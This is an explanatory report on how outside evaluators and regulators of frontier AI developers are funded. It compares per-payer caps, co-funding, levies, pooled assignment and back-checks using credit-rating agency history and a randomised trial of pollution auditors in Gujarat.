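# Funding caps and co-funding rules for bodies that oversee AI developers

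## Who pays for oversight of AI developers, and what funding rules can change

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Some of the outside organisations that oversee them test models for dangerous abilities or audit safety practices, others write the technical standards that testers and auditors apply, and a few are regulators with legal powers. All these oversight bodies need money, and the developers can easily afford to provide it.

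Finance, medicine and pollution control have long faced the question of whether a body can take part of its income from the companies it judges and still report bad news about them. It became a practical question in AI in September 2026, when Anthropic brought in the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly but believes the money should come from a pooled or government source, neither of which exists yet. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

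### Why outside testing is hard to pay for

Testers used to give a model a fixed list of questions and count the right answers. Frontier models now work as agents that carry out long tasks in many steps, and every attempt uses paid computing time. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once. A single run is weak evidence because an agent that passes a task one day may fail it the next, and running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Security testing can have costs beyond computing time. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a harder hacking benchmark would require his team to buy unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to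 $100,000 each, in competition with hostile governments.

Staff are scarce too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety evaluation. It estimated that METR, one of the best-known nonprofits, has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20.

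Overseers need access to models as well as money and staff, and developers mostly grant that access voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry association, describes outside assessment as something its member firms arrange "where appropriate". Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, often through a connection shared with other testers that limits how many requests they can send. "You have to stay on their good side", said Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR. Limited access may help explain why developers do most of the testing themselves. Of the 519 evaluations that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced through 75 system cards (the documents developers publish about their models), 68% were internal.

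### Where the money can come from

Government institutes and regulators get most of their money from taxes. A legislature can also let them charge each company a user fee for reviewing its product, or fund them through a levy on the whole industry. Standards bodies rely on membership dues, sales of their standards, public grants and the working time of experts lent by companies. Private evaluators rely on philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues, and some also do government work.

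Private donors sometimes pay for evidence that public regulators need. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donors' money, granted $200,000 to the nonprofit Apart Research for a six-month task force testing AI manipulation on behalf of the European Union's AI Office. In-kind support, such as free model access, computing credits or borrowed staff, also makes it harder to tell who funds an evaluator, because a developer can give a great deal of it without any payment appearing in the evaluator's books.

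### The rules on offer

An outright ban forbids a body from taking any money from the industry it oversees. This rule is easy to state, but it is hard to comply with when no one else funds the body.

Funding caps allow a body to take industry money but limit its share of the body's income. A per-payer cap limits the share that may come from any one payer, while an industry-share cap limits the share that may come from the regulated industry as a whole. A body that takes a tenth of its income from each of ten developers meets a 10% per-payer cap even though all its income comes from the industry. A co-funding rule lets a body accept industry money only alongside money from other sources, such as a dollar of public funds for each dollar from a developer. A one-for-one rule of this kind limits industry money to half of the body's income, as a 50% industry-share cap does, but it also makes someone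 responsible for finding the other half.

A levy is a compulsory charge on a whole industry, set by rule rather than by contract with one company. In a pooled fund, many companies pay an administrator they do not control, who distributes the money. People often propose the two together, but either can exist alone. Companies could pay into a pool voluntarily, though they could also stop, and a levy can go straight into a regulator's budget. A pool also allows a third party to assign evaluators to companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company could object to its assigned evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose one itself.

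The remaining two rules do not restrict who provides the money. A ban on contingent payment forbids any fee whose existence or size depends on the result. Kalkar and colleagues would bar both bonuses for favourable reports and extra pay for finding more failures, since the latter would reward an evaluator for inflating the count. Disclosure, the least demanding rule anyone proposes, requires the body to publish who paid it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), lists signalling possible conflicts of interest among an evaluator's minimum duties. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, already follows both rules. It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others, states in every public report which arrangement applied, and refuses any funding that depends on its results.

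### Five powers that come with paying

Critics of industry money often object less to the money than to the control that comes with it. A payer can hold five separate powers: paying, setting the amount, choosing the body, ending the funding, and controlling publication. An ordinary consulting contract can give a developer all five, but a developer can also hold some without the others.

Of the powers a developer can have over its evaluator, paying is the least worrying by itself. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, and the firm pays even when the regulator appoints the expert. Setting the amount is a subtler power. A developer that cannot dismiss its evaluator can still fund only one run of each test when eight are needed for sound statistics, and so get an honest report with very little information in it.

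A company that can choose which body oversees it can shop around for a lenient one, as banks did among the credit-rating agencies they paid before the 2008 financial crisis. A funder can also put pressure on an oversight body by threatening to withdraw its money, even if it never does so. Paying in advance and irrevocably partly addresses this problem. Meta did this through a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

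A developer can keep control over publication even when it gives up its other powers, and detailed contract terms determine how that control is divided. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its systems much like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Both reports can be correct, in which case much depends on who decides what is sensitive. SecureBio's rules are stricter. A developer may point out confidential business information before publication but may not remove unfavourable results, and the published report indicates whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

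Developers also have influence over evaluators through access to their models, and no rule about fees removes it. An evaluator that needs access to the next model has a reason to keep its developer happy, even if it has never charged the developer for its work. Brundage and colleagues describe this as an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise future access.

### When leniency pays

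A simple inequality helps to compare the rules. Leniency can mean a milder word, an awkward test left out or a finding held back. It pays an evaluator when

p × V > q × L

Here p is how much leniency lowers the chance of losing the work, V is the future income at stake, q is the chance that somebody exposes the leniency, and L is the loss if they do.

In this example, which uses invented figures, an evaluator has an income of $5 million a year, $2 million of it from one developer. The evaluator looks three years ahead, so V is $6 million. A harsh report would raise the chance of losing the developer by 30 percentage points (p). Leniency has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would drive away the other payers, who bring in $3 million a year, so L is $9 million. Leniency is then worth $1.8 million and has an expected cost of $450,000. The table shows how three changes affect this calculation.

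| Invented case | p | V | q | L | p × V | q × L | Leniency pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30% | $6m | 5% | $9m | $1.8m | $0.45m | Yes |
| 15% per-payer cap, same total income | 30% | $2.25m | 5% | $12.75m | $0.68m | $0.64m | Yes, barely |
| Assignment through a pooled fund | 2% | $6m | 5% | $9m | $0.12m | $0.45m | No |
| Back-checks | 30% | $6m | 25% | $9m | $1.8m | $2.25m | No |

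The per-payer cap lowers V and raises L, because the evaluator now has more income from other payers to lose. On these numbers, that is almost enough. But the calculation assumes that the other payers dislike leniency. If they are also developers, they may prefer it, and a reputation for severity could put all their fees at risk at once. V would then grow back towards the evaluator's whole income, and L would shrink. This is the best argument for an industry-share cap or a co-funding rule, since either brings in payers who would leave over a whitewash but not over a harsh report.

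A ban on developer funding removes the cash from V but leaves the value of future access. Levies and pooled funds mainly lower p, because a developer that can neither withhold the money nor choose the evaluator has few ways left to punish the evaluator. They don't reduce p to zero, since an industry can still lobby to shrink a levy. A contingent fee raises p to 100% for the sum that depends on the result. In the example, a $500,000 bonus for a clean report would by itself exceed the entire expected cost of exposure, and a ban on contingent payment would remove that bonus.

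Disclosure raises q by telling readers which reports to examine hardest. Back-checks, in which someone else repeats part of the work, probably raise it far more. In frontier AI, q is probably low now, because evaluators work under private contracts, on evidence outsiders cannot see, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the tests. Money set aside for repeating evaluations may therefore protect findings as effectively as a limit on fees would.

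The inequality leaves out people who never make the calculation. Brundage and colleagues warn of bias towards the client that may be unconscious. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators and developers' staff come from the same small pool, with shared friends and similar views about which risks matter. An evaluator who sincerely agrees with the developer will go easy on it without being paid to. Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence about which payment model works best to recommend one, so they recommended more research.

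### The arithmetic of caps

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for independence: an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Checking for financial dependence requires a numerical limit, which a per-payer cap provides. But such a cap is difficult to apply because very few companies train frontier models.

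If each developer may fund at most a share c of the budget, n developers can cover at most n × c of it. Under a 15% cap, developers can therefore fund the whole budget only if at least seven of them pay. If only six can pay, at least 10% must come from other sources. With the same six developers, that minimum rises to 40% under a 10% cap and 46% under a 9% cap.

| Developers paying | Minimum from elsewhere, 10% cap | Minimum from elsewhere, 15% cap |
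|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85% |
| 3 | 70% | 55% |
| 6 | 40% | 10% |
| 7 | 30% | none |

These figures are minimums, based on the favorable assumption that every developer hires the same evaluator and pays up to the limit. If the cap applies to all payers and not only developers, several donors would have to fill the gap. With a 10% cap, six developers would need at least four other payers. A government institute funded entirely by a single public grant would exceed such a cap, so the drafter has to exempt public money.

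In a market this small, a per-payer cap is in effect a co-funding rule. If n developers can each pay at most a share c of the budget and other sources provide E, the largest budget the cap allows is E ÷ (1 − n × c). With six developers each paying the maximum share, $1 million of outside money supports a budget of $10 million under a 15% cap but only $2.5 million under a 10% cap. With a single developer as client, the same $1 million allows a fee of about $176,000 under the 15% cap, little more than half the price of the leaderboard run with eight repeats.

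A cap on the share of income that an overseer can take from one developer constrains large firms far less than small ones. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. If Anthropic paid Accenture a full $1 billion in fees over that period, the fees would average $200 million a year. Under a 15% cap, any firm with an annual income above about $1.33 billion could accept that amount, and Accenture takes in tens of billions. A specialist with an annual income of $5 million would exceed the same cap if it took more than $750,000 a year from one developer.

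In one sense the cap restricts the right body. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and so exposed to direct financial dependence on the companies they assess. A large consultancy has a wider reputation to lose, which raises L. But a cap based on the whole firm's income can miss some of its dependence on a developer. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that tie does not appear in any count of fees received. The people who write the reports also work, in practice, for Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, which leads the evaluation. One developer's contract could be a large part of Faculty's income but a negligible part of Accenture's. To limit that dependence, a cap would have to apply to the evaluating unit.

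## Credit-rating agencies paid by the companies they rate

The United States has applied a per-payer cap to credit-rating agencies since 2007. These agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and for about half a century they have earned most of their income from those borrowers. Economists have been able to study this conflict of interest closely because anyone can compare a borrower's rating with whether the borrower later repaid or defaulted.

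### How borrowers came to pay for their own grades

A rating is a letter grade for a bond or other debt, from AAA for the safest down to C, as the US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* explains. John Moody published the first ratings in 1909, in a book that anyone could buy. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that these ratings moved bond yields even though no regulation referred to them, so investors evidently learned something from them.

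Regulators later gave investors a second reason to care about ratings. In the 1930s American regulators began writing ratings into financial rules. In the mid-1970s the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, did the same in its rules for brokers and recognised only certain agencies' ratings. Insurers today must hold more capital against low-rated bonds than against high-rated ones. A company that wants to sell bonds to such buyers therefore needs a good rating, even if the buyers doubt the agency's judgement.

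Investors originally paid for ratings by subscription, but subscribers could easily pass grades on to others, and many investors used ratings without paying. In 1970 Moody's began charging issuers (the companies and governments that sell bonds), and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. The issuer-pays arrangement solved the free-riding problem, since an issuer wants everyone to see its grade. It also gave agencies access to information that issuers did not publish. In return, issuers could choose their agency and take their next bond to another one.

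### Rating shopping, step by step

Before 2008 a bank that wanted to turn home loans into bonds typically went through these steps (the figures are invented):

1. The bank put $1 billion of home loans into a trust, which would sell bonds and repay them out of the homeowners' payments.
2. It divided the bonds into ranked slices, called tranches. Losses on the loans hit the lowest tranche first, so the top tranche could earn an AAA rating even if the loans were risky.
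3. It sent data on the loans to several agencies. Each agency used a model to estimate how large a cushion of lower tranches the top one needed.
4. It compared their preliminary answers. Agency A wanted a 22% cushion and agency B wanted 19%, so B's answer allowed $30 million more AAA debt. If AAA bonds paid 5.5% interest and the lower tranches averaged 8%, choosing B saved $750,000 a year.
5. It hired B, or took B's answer back to A and asked A to reconsider. An agency that lost the deal earned little or nothing from it, and investors never saw its opinion.

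The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* lists rating shopping among the possible causes of inflated grades. An agency collected its full fee only if the bank liked the rating. The bank could also swap loans in and out of the pool until the model gave the grade the bank wanted, whereas a company that issues ordinary bonds can shop around but cannot easily redesign itself to reach a grade.

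Shopping for ratings can inflate them even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each make an unbiased estimate of a security's quality, with independent, normally distributed errors, and the bank buys the highest rating. On average, that rating will exceed the truth by about 0.85 standard deviations. Taking the choice of agency away from the bank would remove this inflation, but capping fees would not, because no agency has shaded its opinion.

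There is evidence that agencies also inflated their ratings. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* examined collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which repackage slices of other debt, often the riskier slices of mortgage securities, into new tranches. It found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Shopping alone should have produced the opposite result, because the missing second rating would often have been the unfavourable one. Agencies also adjusted their results upwards when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. This is called catering, where an agency loosens its standards to keep the business.

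### The evidence that payment raised ratings

The most direct test uses S&P's switch in 1974 from charging investors to charging issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after the switch. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. The rise occurred only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit.

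This design deals with several other explanations, such as a recession or a new SEC rule in the mid-1970s, because these would probably have affected both agencies, while only S&P changed who paid it. But the comparison cannot establish whether the earlier, lower ratings were better. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies adopted issuer-pay, their ratings predicted defaults more accurately and promptly relative to those of investor-paid agencies. On that reading, S&P's ratings rose because issuers shared more information. The pattern across bonds better fits an incentive to please issuers, though an agency might also do more work for a larger fee. Switching to issuer-pay very probably raised ratings, but how much of the rise was bias remains in dispute.

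In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) separated one agency's judgement from its calculations by comparing the AAA portion that its main model implied for each of 916 CDOs with the portion it approved. In the working-paper version, which covers CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, they reported that the approved AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied. If the model supported $700 million of AAA debt, an average adjustment would have raised that to about $785 million. CDOs with the smallest AAA portions under the model received the largest adjustments, and those with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

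Defenders of the agencies usually blame their models. *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, by staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, describes how Moody's estimated losses on mortgage pools from the features of the loans. Models of this kind gave too little weight to the chance that homeowners across the country would default at the same time. An agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake. Griffin and Tang's results weaken this defence, because the raw model outputs were more accurate than the final ratings. But they had no investor-paid CDO ratings for comparison, and their design does not show that fees caused the adjustments. Analysts may have adjusted the results for unusual deals out of habit, to bring them closer to those of familiar ones.

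Efing and Hau (2014), in *Structured debt ratings*, found that agencies gave better ratings to asset-backed and mortgage-backed securities from issuers that brought them more business, after controlling for credit risk and for fixed differences between issuers. An earlier version of the study, on European securities, found the effect strongest in the run-up to the crisis and for deals with the worst collateral. The study is the closest test of the idea behind a per-payer cap. Agencies may be favouring good customers, but cause may also run the other way, because an issuer that shops around will give more business to the agency that already rates it generously. Under either explanation, the issuer's ability to choose its agency contributes to the result.

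Competition may not make rating agencies less lenient when issuers pay them. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, a third agency in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. As Fitch grew, the incumbents' ratings rose, matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well. This fits an issuer-pays market, where a new competitor gives issuers another place to shop for a rating. But Fitch's growth was not random and may have been fastest in industries where ratings were already rising for some other reason. The study also did not compare agencies paid by issuers with agencies paid by others.

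Competition from an agency with different customers seems to have improved S&P's ratings. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* (Xia, 2014) examines what happened when Egan-Jones, a small agency then paid by investors, began covering companies that S&P already rated. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so S&P's ratings of them might have improved anyway. The study is also better evidence for having a second opinion than for having investors pay, since any credible rival could have made lenient ratings easier to notice.

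Rating agencies have long argued that concern for their reputation keeps them honest, because nobody would pay for ratings that investors ignored. The argument has some force when investors buy the ratings themselves, as they did with a book sold in 1909, but it is weaker when regulation requires buyers to use ratings, because an issuer then pays partly for permission to sell to them. The three largest agencies kept their market position despite their failures, and still had 91% of the industry's revenue when the Congressional Research Service wrote about them after the crisis. A law requiring AI developers to buy audits could protect lenient auditors in the same way, unless buyers or regulators could tell a good audit from a bad one.

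### The 10% cap

SEC Rule 17g-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) lets a credit-rating agency accept payment from issuers for ratings, and from subscribers who own investments that a rating could affect, if the agency discloses and manages these conflicts of interest. But the agency may not issue or maintain a rating at the request of anyone who provided 10% or more of its net revenue in the last completed financial year.

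The calculation includes everything the client bought from the agency, including services unrelated to ratings. From 2010, India required agencies to disclose when they did other work for the issuers they rated. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* draws on research that used those disclosures and concludes that income from such work remains a source of conflict.

When the SEC adopted the rule in June 2007, some commenters wanted agencies to manage this conflict rather than avoid it. The SEC refused, reasoning that a client providing 10% of an agency's revenue could have substantial influence over it, and that the agency would find it hard to stay impartial when the client might leave. It also called 10% a "very high" threshold.

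The SEC's cap on income from any one client was so high for the largest agencies that it made almost no difference. Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings in 2015, so a client could pay its rating business nearly $230 million a year without reaching the cap. An agency could still have reason to please a bank that paid far less. Like any per-payer cap, it also did not limit total income from issuers. It could not have prevented the mortgage crisis, because most of the securities that failed already existed when the SEC adopted it.

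The cap was a serious obstacle for small agencies, and the SEC repeatedly made exceptions. In 2008 it temporarily exempted two newly registered agencies, LACE Financial and Realpoint, because they had earned the relevant revenue before the rule existed. The SEC required LACE to disclose that one client provided more than 10% of its revenue. Two years later it fined LACE $20,000. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Kroll Rating Company Lace In Trouble With SEC*, LACE had allegedly won the exemption by misstating how much that client paid. An agency can easily evade a cap that relies on its own unaudited figures.

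New owners then took over both agencies and wanted to switch from charging subscribers to charging issuers. Kroll, which had bought LACE, told the SEC that the fee for a single issuer-paid job could exceed 10% of its annual revenue. The SEC exempted Kroll in 2011 and Morningstar, Realpoint's successor, in 2012, and extended each exemption twice. It wanted new competitors for the large agencies, and a strict cap would have kept those competitors small. Becker and Milbourn's results suggest that adding issuer-paid competitors may not improve ratings.

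Egan-Jones, the investor-paid rival in Xia's study, had less success. By the 2020s much of its business was rating privately placed debt. In 2022 the SEC found that Egan-Jones had wilfully broken the 10% rule, and the agency settled without admitting or denying the finding. In December 2025 Egan-Jones applied for an exemption from the rule because an insurer had requested so many ratings that the insurer's fees would exceed 10% of Egan-Jones's revenue for the year.

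In March, the SEC (2026) refused to exempt Egan-Jones from the funding cap. Kroll and Morningstar, which had received exemptions, worked in commercial mortgage securities, where few banks arranged deals, while Egan-Jones had many potential clients. The SEC also gave weight to whether ratings were public. Kroll and Morningstar had published theirs, and other agencies usually rated the same deals. Egan-Jones typically gave its private ratings only to the client, so outsiders had little chance of spotting a lenient one. An evaluator of frontier AI models has very few possible clients, so it would easily meet the first test for an exemption, but it would fail the second if it reported only to the developer.

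### The Franken amendment

In 2010 the Senate passed a more radical reform, which Senator Al Franken had proposed as part of the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill. It would have created a board to choose which agency gave each new structured security (one built from pools of loans or other debts) its first rating. Issuers would still have paid for that rating, but they would no longer have chosen the agency. The reform would therefore have dealt with issuers shopping among honest agencies for the best rating, as well as with pressure on dishonest ones.

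The final law replaced the board with section 939F, which required the SEC to study the idea first. After the study, the SEC was to set up by rule, "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", an assignment system that prevented issuers from selecting their agency. That wording left the decision to the SEC. Congress also told it to give thorough consideration to Franken's version.

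The SEC asked for public comments in May 2011 and sent its report to Congress on 18 December 2012, about five months after the deadline. According to the law firm Orrick, the report discussed an assignment system and two alternatives: modifying an existing SEC programme that let agencies not hired by the issuer see its data so that they could publish their own ratings, and changing how agencies earned their fees. The report recommended only a roundtable to discuss the findings. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) described SEC staff as wanting more research before they decided.

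No assignment system followed, so issuers continued to choose their rating agencies. In 2014 the SEC instead adopted narrower rules, including one to keep sales and marketing away from rating decisions, from which it could exempt small agencies.

The Structured Finance Association (2021), an industry group, was still arguing against assignment more than a decade after the Senate vote. It warned that a board would replace one potential conflict with another, and the judgement of many investors with that of a few people. It also predicted that the quality of service would fall. That last objection is the hardest to dismiss, because a rota that protects strict agencies from losing work may also protect careless ones. An assignment system therefore needs a way to check the work and drop agencies that do it badly. The SEC never ran a pilot that could have measured how serious the problem was,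 though researchers in India tested random assignment on pollution auditors.

### When investors pay

Having investors pay for ratings looks like a simpler remedy, since prospective lenders should want accurate ones. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, modeled competition between agencies paid by investors and agencies paid by the companies they rate. In the model, investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings but do not take over the market, partly because other investors benefit without paying.

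Investor-paid ratings have not been consistently better than issuer-paid ones. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones's ratings of corporate bonds with those of three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Investors can also have conflicts of interest, since those who already own a bond may prefer a high rating to a correct one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research suggesting that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny by the rated company's own investors can counteract this.

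The clearest recent example is American life insurers' purchases of debt with private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to the party that paid for them or to a small group of investors. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) reports that life insurers' holdings of this debt grew tenfold to $478 billion in 2025, or 8% of the assets in their general accounts. Insurers say they use private ratings to protect sensitive information, but they also have a reason to want high ratings, because these reduce the capital they must hold.

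Drexler and Polacek tested these two explanations using new capital charges proposed in 2017 by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate their rules. The charges would affect some insurers more than others. Insurers facing larger increases in their charges increased their use of private ratings more than the others did. If confidentiality were the main motive, both groups should have increased their use by similar amounts.

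Privately rated bonds also turned out riskier than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. From 2020 to 2025 they were 0.5% more likely to default, which Drexler and Polacek equate to inflating a rating by one notch, such as from A− to A. Among bonds rated investment grade (relatively safe), the gap was 1.3%, or three notches. Insurers earned an extra 1.26 percentage points of yield on the privately rated bonds they bought. Part of that compensated them for holding debt that is harder to sell, so the yield gap alone would exaggerate how much the agencies had inflated the ratings.

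In June 2026, Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School similarly found that assets with a private rating were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as those with the same public grade, according to The Royal Gazette. The loss rates were still below 1%, though the years studied were fairly calm. The researchers estimated that insurers might need up to $4.5 billion more capital a year, Institutional Investor reported. Kroll's rating agency, now called KBRA, sells private ratings and disputed the study's methods in *Private Credit*.

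Agencies have also had a strong incentive to produce private ratings quickly. *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (Harris and Healy, 2025) reported that smaller agencies had gained market share by providing them. Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts, according to *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026). That is about one rating per analyst every two working days. The agency's founder, Sean Egan, defends the business.

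Outside payers protect findings only if they would stop paying over a lenient report, and an insurer has no reason to stop if generous ratings on its investments let it hold less capital. A co-funding rule for AI evaluators would have the same problem if the second payer were, for example, an investor in the developer or a business customer that needed a favourable report to justify using the developer's model.

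Insurance regulators have responded by adding checks on the ratings. Since 2022, insurers have had to give the NAIC the agency's written reasoning for each private rating. Since 2024, a bond without that report can receive a designation equivalent to CCC, far down the scale, which requires $23.80 of capital for every $100 of the bond. Since January 2026, regulators have been able to challenge a rating they consider unreasonable, for instance by comparing the bond's yield with those of bonds that other agencies put in the same grade. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported in September that the NAIC planned further checks on ratings and on how insurers value these investments.

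## A randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The SEC never tested whether assigning raters would work, but the Indian state of Gujarat tested the same idea on pollution auditors. In 2009 and 2010, researchers working with the state's pollution regulator chose and paid the auditors for some industrial plants, while other plants kept choosing and paying their own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results, which are stronger evidence than the comparisons of credit ratings because plants were assigned to the new system at random.

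### The system before the trial

In 1995 farmers took Gujarat's government to court for letting factories dump effluent into an irrigation canal. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the trial's funders, the High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to submit audits. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported once a year to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

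The scheme's safeguards required auditors to have relevant science degrees and to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for false reports. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Plants outside the new system paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

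A per-payer cap would have done little here, because all the plants paying an audit team wanted a clean report. The court's scheme allowed each team up to 15 plants a year. A team with 15 plants paying equal fees would have earned less than 7% of its audit income from each, which is below the SEC's 10% limit for rating agencies.

### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into the new system and left 240 in the old one as a control group. The new system had four parts:

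1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. That was enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen.
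4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In the second year, auditors could earn a bonus if the back-check confirmed their report, whether or not the plant passed. A ban on contingent payment for AI evaluators should therefore still allow pay for accuracy.

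### How often auditors misreported

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of control plants, whose auditors had no reason to expect them. This gave the researchers a second measurement of the same pollutants at nearly the same time, which studies of ratings lack. In the control group, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit.

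The pattern was clearest for suspended particulate matter, the fine solids in smoke. Auditors reported that 93% of control plants met the limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention:

| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
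| Control plants | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the new system | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks did not show this clustering, which is evidence against an innocent explanation for it. They would have shown it too if plants had spent just enough on filters to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, from about 29% of readings to about 5%. Auditors in the new system still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit, as the table shows.

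Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at control plants, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. The difference also suggests that much of the misreporting was deliberate, since a firm that can report accurately at one plant presumably knows when it is not doing so at another. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about evaluators who go easy on a company because they sincerely share its views.

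### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped.

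The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, which risked the harshest penalties if audits were accurate. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, more than 70% of the board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. For plants less than 50% over the limit, fewer than 10% of responses were that severe. More honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

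In each year, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report, and the new system made no clear difference to that share. Even where funding rules protect an auditor's findings, they cannot make a company submit to an audit.

### What the trial cannot separate

The researchers introduced the new system as a package, because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee but no back-checks could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. With back-checks but no assignment, plants could still choose whom to hire, so auditors would have a reason to be known as lenient. Assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the work.

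The trial offers some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Auditors in that system reported more pollution even in the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy, and the pollution they reported rose by about a further 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors at control plants also became more accurate after a recent back-check at one of their plants. But the researchers did not randomise either change, so other factors could have contributed.

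Higher pay alone probably explains little. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the control group's average, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000. A typical auditor therefore made less profit from an honest audit under the new system than from a fabricated one under the old system.

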